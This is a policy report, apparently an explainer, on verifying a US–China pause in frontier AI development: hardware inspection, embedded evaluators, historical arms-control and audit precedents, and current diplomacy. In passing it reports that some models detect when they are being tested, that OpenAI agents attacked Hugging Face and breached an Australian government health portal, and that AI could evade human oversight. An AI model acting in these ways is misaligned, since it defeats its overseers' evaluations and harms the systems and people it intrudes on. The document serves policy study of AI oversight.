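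The other option is to let chips run only models that can't do AI research. But a pause is supposed to let people keep using existing models, and those already write most of Anthropic's code. Excluding such models would remove some of the companies' most valuable products. If they were allowed, inspectors would still have to check how people used them.

Scher is still unsure how well countries could verify a ban on research, and thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem. If AI becomes able to do the research by itself, anyone cheating will need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

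### Can a limit on recursive self-improvement be measured?

Researchers have no agreed measure of recursive self-improvement. The share of code that AI writes is easy to report, but it doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive. Inspectors could instead test whether models were improving faster than their known compute and methods would explain. Scher thinks such tests could only show inspectors where to investigate, because researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities accurately and some models detect when they are being tested.

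Better data would help with the predictions. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for companies to share more about how compute, data and model design relate to capability. It argues that publishing industry-wide figures is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries, because leading companies in both probably know them already.

A limit on which models may do the research would be easier to check, because inspectors would not have to measure how fast AI was improving itself. Anthropic's 14-day rule for new frontier models is an example. If the company declared which chips it used for research on more capable models, inspectors could repeat a sample of the agents' work and confirm that it came from an older model.

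A limit on large training runs would also interrupt the process, since AI agents can't produce a much stronger successor without training it. But the agents could keep designing one, and a company with a year of unused designs might advance very quickly when the pause ended. The agreement would therefore also need rules for the restart.

### How could both sides trust the equipment?

The host country would worry about espionage and sabotage, because the inspectors' devices would sit in its most sensitive buildings. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple design, publish it and perhaps develop it together, so that engineers on each side could search it for flaws.

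A good design does not guarantee that the delivered devices follow it. The host would therefore scan them and pick some at random to take apart. To examine a chip, engineers remove its layers one by one and photograph each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. The manufacturer can't know in advance which devices the host will choose. Suppose an American factory sends 1,000 sensors to China and has secretly altered 100 of them. If Chinese engineers take apart 30, they have a

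1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

chance of finding at least one altered sensor. If the factory had altered only one, their chance would be just 3%. Random examination is therefore good protection against widespread sabotage but poor protection against a single spying device. To limit what such a device could reveal, the host could keep all the sensors off the internet and physically restrict how much data they send.

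The inspectors would worry that the host might tamper with the devices after installation, so they could use sealed cases that show signs of interference and return at random times to check them. Complex chips would still be hard to trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique provides enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and they designed the gateway to avoid relying on any jointly trusted chip.

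### How close is this to working?

Some of the equipment is now in pilot projects. Amodo, which also hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, is using a rack of H200s to combine network taps with *DiFR*'s method of comparing answers. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures and successes. Amodo's article does not report results from either project.

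Baker and colleagues expected that most technical checks could still be evaded until researchers made substantial progress. They recommended pilot projects, then attacks by world-class security teams, before mass production. They identified only $4.1 million in 2024 funding for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for chip-based mechanisms more broadly. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

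If a pause began before the equipment was ready, the two countries could switch off any chips inspectors could not check. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback when monitoring leaves doubt, and a power meter could easily confirm that the chips were off. But the pause would then cost more for every chip inspectors could not check, because those chips could not serve customers.

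## Who would inspect, and what have rival countries let each other see before?

No existing organisation could check a joint pause in both countries. The best inspectors would probably be joint teams from the two governments, visiting each site together under rules that protect unrelated secrets. Some American companies have begun to admit independent evaluators, but most of their evaluations do not test whether a company has kept a promise. Rival governments have opened audit firms, nuclear test sites and chemical plants to outsiders before, often after years of refusal.

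### What have embedded evaluators been allowed to do?

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give an outside team ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He called this access the key step in verifying any pacing commitment, and compared the team to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI that day.

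Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

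The arrangement that began in October is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company now gives employee-like access to a team from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR takes no payment for evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. Its six staff at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block their reports. It can remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can then tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

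In a separate project, METR used such access to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported. An agreement on pacing would need measurements like this one.

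But outsiders can't check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. A Chinese official could read METR's conclusion but would have to take most of it on trust.

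METR has also been willing to contradict a company in public. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger from AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's June clause names nobody to settle such a dispute.

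OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November. Besides METR, they are Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models for deceptive or otherwise unwanted behaviour, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. The terms are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
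| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to undermine safeguards | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and fix faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

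Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the assessors' access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for keeping so much control over what the assessors can investigate.

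Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For a pause, this is the most important gap, because that checking would be an inspector's job. Mowshowitz also quotes three safety researchers who see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to fire them, their colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an inspector.

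Evaluators also have trouble getting through all the evidence. Two METR employees and another researcher spent six days at the company investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or hard to understand. An inspector who had to read the records of thousands of research agents would have the same problem.

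### Could an American evaluator work inside a Chinese company?

METR handled confidential information from four competing American companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and none of them had the right to approve the published report. Rivals can therefore trust the same evaluator, at least when they are in the same country. They are more cautious about examining each other. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed stress-testing each other's public models but did not quite reach an agreement (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

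An American evaluator with employee-like access to a developer in Hangzhou would see its code, training methods and customers' data. The evaluator might also see smuggled Nvidia chips or work done for the Chinese military, either of which could lead to American sanctions. The developer would have to assume that US intelligence agencies would want to question the evaluator afterwards.

A Chinese evaluator in San Francisco would worry Washington at least as much, because the American companies are ahead and have more to lose. An experienced researcher could remember a useful training method without copying any files. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organisations to support intelligence work, so even an honest evaluator could not credibly promise to keep everything from the government. American officials already think Beijing tolerates technology theft. The three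 US agencies that complained about distillation in September said the campaigns probably had "Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

Hackers might also target the evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that held secrets from both OpenAI and DeepSeek would attract much more capable attackers. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers it had caught trying to hack the international chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague.

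China has no equivalent of METR's position at Anthropic. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service. The latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework also asks developers to validate safety during training. But no rule gives an independent evaluator ongoing access while a company develops a model. Beijing could probably order a developer to admit inspectors, but neither side has much experience with such inspections.

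Narrower access would reduce the risk of spying. An inspector checking only whether a large training run took place does not need a company laptop or an invitation to research meetings. Governments have negotiated this kind of limited access several times, and some of the terms they agreed on might work for AI.

### The audit inspections of 2022

The agreement on auditors is the closest example of Beijing letting American officials examine private firms in China. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, describes the board as a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its rules and budget. The board also inspects foreign auditors, but China kept it out for more than a decade, citing sovereignty and state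 secrecy. A 2013 memorandum let the board request documents for enforcement cases but not conduct inspections.

China agreed to let the board inspect Chinese auditors after the United States threatened to stop trading in Chinese companies' shares. In 2020 investigators found that Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, had invented about $300 million in sales. That December, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law. Under the law, a company's shares would stop trading if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row, which put well over a hundred Chinese companies at risk. In April 2022 Chinese regulators proposed relaxing their own confidentiality rules, and the two sides signed a Statement of Protocol that August.

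Under the protocol, the board alone chose which firms and audits to inspect. Its staff could see complete working papers, keep the information they needed and interview anyone who had worked on the audits. For some sensitive material, such as personal data, they could read the papers but not take copies. Chinese regulators said that the board would receive the documents through them and that they would take part in the interviews.

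More than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the board declared that it had obtained complete access, which ended the immediate threat of delisting. It later reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits.

Much of this would suit AI. The inspected firms were private, the inspectors worked quickly once they had permission, and China agreed to let them choose what to look at. Hong Kong was also a convenient place to meet. But working papers are much less dangerous to reveal than model weights, and AI inspectors would have to visit the data centres.

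Washington would also have less leverage over AI companies than it had in the audit dispute. It could then threaten Chinese companies' access to American investors' money, which they badly wanted, but it already withholds its best chips from them. It could still threaten to cut off more of the chips they rent abroad, or offer to relax some controls in return for inspections. The audit agreement also provided only for American officials to inspect firms in China. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a one-sided arrangement for AI, so American companies would have to open their data centres as well.

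Companies with especially sensitive papers could avoid the audit inspections by delisting from American exchanges. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure did not harm the agreement, because the board was only protecting investors in companies that stayed. But a pause would fail if the most secretive developers could opt out.

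### The nuclear test measurements of 1988

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let scientists from the other side measure a nuclear explosion at its main test site. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it. The United States doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately from a distance, so it wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and estimate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviet Union preferred seismometers.

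The two governments agreed to try both methods in a Joint Verification Experiment. Formal talks on testing began in November 1987, the two sides visited each other's test sites in January 1988, and they signed the agreement in May. Soviet scientists measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The process took about ten months, even though the two countries were still aiming nuclear missiles at each other.

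A cable so close to a bomb could also pick up electrical signals that revealed something about the bomb's design. The treaty's verification protocol, signed in 1990, therefore let the host install devices that blocked them. It also required the inspecting country to bring two identical sets of measuring equipment. The host chose which set to use and could take the other away to examine, much as a host could take apart randomly chosen AI sensors.

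Amodo, the engineering firm testing verification equipment, cites the experiment as a model for AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests that verification research may be suitable for rivals to share, because it need not reveal much about how to build stronger models.

An AI version would be easier to arrange than the original in one respect, because it could use a model that a spy would gain nothing by copying. Each country could retrain an old model whose weights and methods were already public, while the other tried to detect and measure the training run. This would test the equipment and the inspectors' working relationship before either government had to reveal anything valuable.

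It would not solve the hardest problem, finding secret activity, and neither did the original. In 1988 each side knew exactly where and when the explosion would take place, so the measurements did not show that either could find a secret test. The treaty also did not come into force until December 1990, more than two years after the experiment and seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test, so the Americans never used their new right to measure one. In AI, several generations of models might be released during a two-year delay.

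Private scientists had moved faster than the governments. In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near Semipalatinsk, and the first station was running by July. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing the next year, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during its tests. A private agreement between AI companies could also get inspectors into a building quickly, but a government could still stop them from seeing what they most needed to see.

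### The nuclear laboratories in the 1990s

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists worked together for several years in the 1990s. The US laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began building contacts with their Chinese counterparts in about 1994. The scientists discussed topics such as arms control verification and the protection of nuclear material, using only unclassified information. Their most practical project was a demonstration in July 1998 of how cameras, sensors and access controls could guard nuclear material. They held it at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing, which kept American visitors away from Chinese weapons work.

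Experts from the two countries cooperated in these exchanges, but neither side inspected the other's weapons. In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, published a report accusing China of stealing design information about American nuclear warheads. Relations were already very bad because American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade earlier that month, and the exchanges stopped.

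There was little public evidence that the exchanges had caused the losses. The best-known case concerned the W88 warhead, and the Chinese document that alarmed American investigators dated from 1988, before the programme began. But in an April 1999 assessment, US intelligence agencies listed espionage, contacts with scientists, conferences and publications among the ways China had obtained nuclear information. The agencies could not determine how much each had contributed, which made it very hard to defend any contact as harmless.

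The same could happen with AI, and more easily. If a Chinese model suddenly improved six months after inspectors visited San Francisco, some American politicians would blame the inspections, and nobody could prove them wrong. Detailed logs of what each inspector saw would help, as would equipment that gives inspectors only a yes or no answer, which would leave them with fewer secrets to pass on.

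Individual scientists also suffered. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked at Los Alamos, spent about nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. Prosecutors then dropped 58 of the 59 charges against him, and he pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted data. Many of the best candidates for a joint AI inspection team would be researchers who speak both languages and have worked in both countries, and they would have good reason to ask for legal protection before joining.

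The two countries eventually resumed cooperation on guarding nuclear material, holding another demonstration in 2005 and opening a nuclear security centre in Beijing in 2016. But a pause in AI development could not survive a six-year interruption. Its inspections would need to continue through a spying scandal, perhaps by replacing the accused inspectors while leaving the monitoring equipment in place.

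### Managed access to chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules for showing inspectors a sensitive site without showing them everything. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at any suspected site with no right of refusal, but later backed away because it had secrets of its own. Britain held practice inspections at its own military sites in the late 1980s to find out how much a host could hide while still proving that it had no chemical weapons. Governments finished the treaty in 1992, after more than a decade of negotiation, and it came into force in 1997.

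The treaty's solution was managed access, under which the host can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Its Verification Annex lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. Inspectors may have to choose some buildings at random instead of searching them all. When they take a sample, the host can ask them to test only whether it contains banned or controlled chemicals. A host that denies access to something must make every reasonable effort to show another way that it is complying.

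Some of these rules would suit a data centre well. Inspectors could choose racks at random, and the host could cover labels that identified customers. A test that reports only whether a chip is training would be similar to the restricted chemical analysis. But the rule about logging off computers would defeat an AI inspection, because inspectors would need to check what the computers were doing.

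Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects, even an undeclared one. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside. The delay matters less for chemical equipment, which is hard to remove unseen while inspectors watch the vehicles leaving. A developer could erase or copy a model in far less time without sending out a vehicle. But it could not easily remove 10,000 chips in four and a half days, so a delayed inspection would still be useful for finding undeclared hardware.

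No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the US State Department has said in recent years that it can't certify China's compliance with the convention, partly because of Chinese research on toxins. Governments may fear that finding nothing would embarrass them, or that the other side would retaliate with a request of its own. An AI agreement that relied on challenge inspections could have the same weakness, so routine visits to randomly chosen sites would be more dependable.

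China, which has one of the world's largest chemical industries, has hosted hundreds of routine inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) since 1997. A member country can reject individual inspectors on the organisation's list before they take part in any visit. China has its own reason to want the OPCW involved, because its inspectors also oversee the destruction of chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

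So Beijing doesn't object on principle to foreign inspectors in private factories. But chemical inspections are probably easier to accept than AI inspections would be, because the rules are the same for every member, the inspectors don't work for Washington, and most chemical plants contain nothing as valuable as a frontier model. The United States has also limited what inspectors can do at home. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required that no samples leave the country for analysis, and a law passed the next year lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If Washington wanted similar exceptions for AI, China would probably want them too.

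Routine inspections did not prevent all cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, but OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

### Which inspector could both countries accept?

Five kinds of inspector could check a pause, and each has a different weakness:

| Inspector | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
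|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | They know how frontier developers work | They are mostly American and depend on companies' permission |
| National AI institutes | Governments can give them legal powers | Each would be checking companies from its own country |
| Paired US and Chinese teams | Both countries see the evidence for themselves | Each side would suspect the other's inspectors of spying |
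| A neutral third country | Neither rival runs the inspection | Few neutral countries have enough experts |
| An international body | Its rules would apply to every member | It would probably take years to set up |

National institutes could start by inspecting sites in their own countries, but their budgets are small. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that the US Commerce Department's testing centre has $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. In China, responsibility is divided among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Many of the leading specialists work at research institutes that have no power to demand a company's records.

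More money wouldn't solve the problem of trust. If the American institute certified OpenAI and a Chinese one certified DeepSeek, each government would be relying on its rival to police the rival's own companies. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this problem out of their comparison of verification methods, but they acknowledge that sovereignty may become an obstacle before technology does.

China and the United States have used a neutral country for an inspection before, with poor results. In 1993 American intelligence claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, Saudi officials inspected the ship in the port of Dammam with Chinese representatives and American technical advisers present. They found none of the suspected chemicals, and all three sides signed a statement that said so. The neutral host made the inspection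 possible but did not make the accusation less damaging. Washington refused to apologise, and people in China still cite the case as a humiliation.

A neutral country would be more useful as a place to meet or to keep sealed records. Britain has the expertise to do more, but it is a close American ally. Singapore is easier for both sides to accept but does not develop frontier models, as Jungpil Hahn notes in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*.

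An international body could recruit inspectors from many countries, so that neither rival's citizens would have to visit the other's most sensitive sites. It could also give countries a reason to join. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an AI agreement could share safe applications with its members, much as the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency help theirs with peaceful uses of chemistry and nuclear energy. China might prefer an international body. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Chinese support for discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations.

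The drawback is that inspections could take too long to start. The OPCW began work more than four years after negotiators finished the treaty, whereas the response window in Gan's game is 12 months at most. The workload would also be large. The OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year before the Covid pandemic, and visiting each of the world's 500 or so largest data centres once a year would take about twice as many inspections.

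Paired teams could begin sooner because only two governments would need to agree. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. For AI, one team with members from both countries could visit sites in each. All its members would see the same readings at the same time, so neither government would have to rely on a report with the evidence removed. The host would escort the team and could reject individual inspectors, but could not choose which racks the team examined.

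American evaluators could train the US members of these teams, and China would need to find people with similar skills. Experts from the two countries already talk to each other. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Shih and colleagues, drawing on past cooperation between the two countries, say public authorities and companies will also have to help work out arrangements both sides can accept.

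The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries share their approaches to testing models for dangerous capabilities, which would be a cautious way for future inspectors to start working together. The inspectors could then practise on a published model in a small data centre in each country. If the governments chose and trained inspectors only after agreeing on a pause, much of the pause could be over before the first visit.

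## What do existing international AI arrangements offer?

No existing international arrangement would be enough for a joint pause. A sufficient one would include both the United States and China, cover the companies that build frontier models, limit development, allow inspections and penalise breaches. The voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 come closest to limiting development, but most leading Chinese developers never signed them and nobody inspects the companies that did. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of dangerous incidents, but neither has offered to slow AI development.

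### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government, which organised the summit with South Korea, emphasised that Chinese and Emirati companies had joined American ones in promising not to build models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories. More companies, including several from China (MLex, 2025), had signed by 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MiniMax and 01.AI had joined Zhipu, but DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance had not.

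Each signatory decides for itself what level of severe risk would be intolerable. It also has to assess its models throughout their lifecycle, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Such promises would produce a joint pause only by coincidence. If Zhipu decided that a model able to copy itself posed an intolerable risk, while OpenAI decided that the risk was manageable, Zhipu would have to stop but OpenAI could continue without breaking its promise.

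Published thresholds would at least show where such differences lay, but Zhipu did not share its own by the deadline, the next summit in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. The lack of a published policy matters less for 01.AI, which said in January 2025 that it would stop training very large models.

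The commitments include no inspections. Companies agree to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing risks, but a company can answer that none are. There is also no penalty for breaking a commitment, so a company that secretly trained a model above its own threshold would face only criticism if somebody found out.

### Do the AI summits bring the two countries together?

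The American and Chinese governments have both taken part in the summits, but they have often declined to sign the same text. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In Seoul, the leaders of the United States, nine other countries and the European Union signed a declaration (reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), but China did not.

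The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the law firm Freshfields. The thresholds would cover dangers such as help with biological weapons and an ability to evade human oversight. This was more useful for a pause, because companies in different countries could have used the same thresholds to decide when to stop. But China did not sign the ministers' statement either, and the Paris summit ended without the thresholds. China did sign the summit's final declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign, but it was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable.

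The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, along with more than 80 other countries. The declaration was voluntary and focused on spreading the benefits of AI. The summits give the two governments a regular place to meet, but since the Bletchley summit they have signed the same declaration only when it required very little of them.

The summits also encouraged governments to set up national institutes for testing AI. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science. Its members have tested the same models together to find out why their results differ, a problem that inspectors from two countries would also face. China is not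 a member. Its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, connects existing research institutions and has no power to inspect companies.

IFP recommends that countries with national institutes work together on verification technology and guidelines for automated AI research. It does not limit this to members of the network, so a Chinese institution could take part if Beijing and Washington allowed it.

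### The United Nations and China's new organisation

The UN has the widest membership of any existing forum. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research on AI's risks and benefits once a year. It cannot tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI, so it could not examine the classified sites that would worry both countries during a pause.

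The United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, although two American and two Chinese experts serve on it as individuals. The panel's reports could still support a pause indirectly by persuading both governments that losing control of AI is a serious danger. Each would then have less reason to cheat.

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). WAICO sits outside the UN system, and its members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), but not the United States.

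The founding agreement commits WAICO to international cooperation and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Those aims don't include limiting or inspecting AI development. Xi Jinping presented the organisation as a response to developing countries and promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

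Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended WAICO's launch and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". That is a reasonable principle for deciding who should benefit from AI, but a pause could begin with the handful of companies in two countries that do most frontier development. WAICO might be more useful later, if China used it to persuade other members not to host secret projects.

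The United States is unlikely to give any global body power over AI while Trump is president. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An agreement between the United States and China may therefore be easier to reach than one through the UN.

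### What have the two governments agreed?

The official record is short:

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | Agreement to hold government talks |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | No joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Peru | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to hold a government dialogue |
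| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | The AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Washington |

The Geneva talks suffered from a mismatch in the two sides' delegations and aims. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China mainly wanted to stabilise relations, while the United States wanted a specialised discussion of AI risks. Verification talks would go badly if only one delegation could discuss chips and training runs.

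Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of this first round of diplomacy modest. The clearest result was the understanding Biden and Xi reached in Peru. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but leaves both countries free to use AI in the surrounding warning and communication systems. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two countries to look for red lines both could accept.

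The Peru understanding shows that the two leaders can agree on a limit to the use of AI. But neither country had to give up anything it wanted, since no government was planning to let a computer decide to use nuclear weapons. The understanding also included no way to check compliance. A pause would require both countries to give up something valuable, and each would want proof that the other had done so.

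After Geneva, the two governments held no official AI dialogue for more than two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Trump and Xi agreed to resume it in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment considered some scepticism about official talks appropriate but supported them because people could misuse a model from either country to cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

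### What did the September meeting produce?

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September, 12 days after Amodei's first pacing essay. That morning, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too, as WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) reported. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account in Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as 'very productive'*. Xi also wanted joint efforts against the misuse of AI and said that people must keep it under control, but he did not suggest slowing down.

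Each government then published its own list of results. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight. It includes an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American list, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has almost the same wording on AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither list's AI entry mentions verification or a limit on development.

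The American version replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, which researchers normally reserve for AI that does not exist yet. The difference hardly matters in a promise to exchange views, but if the two governments negotiated a limit on "super intelligence", they would first have to agree on whether it covered today's models or only future ones.

Trump's remarks to reporters on the Saturday made the limits of the deal clearer. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". His unwillingness to open up American AI may be the bigger obstacle to a joint pause, since even a president who wanted to slow down would have to give Chinese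 inspectors some access.

China has also suspended security talks over an unrelated dispute, halting talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI dialogue could stop the same way, and if the two governments were using it to settle disputes about a pause, they would lose it when relations were worst.

### Could the incident channel help with a pause?

The incident channel is meant for warnings about dangerous AI behaviour, such as an agent breaking into computers in the other country. Its practical details remain unsettled. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

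In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo said that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share, and technical staff would have to handle the reports. Without a reporting requirement, companies might not disclose incidents for months. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and according to the publication Information Age, the Australian government did not learn of it until September. If an American company can take that long to tell a close US ally, China could not count on a prompt warning unless the law required companies to report.

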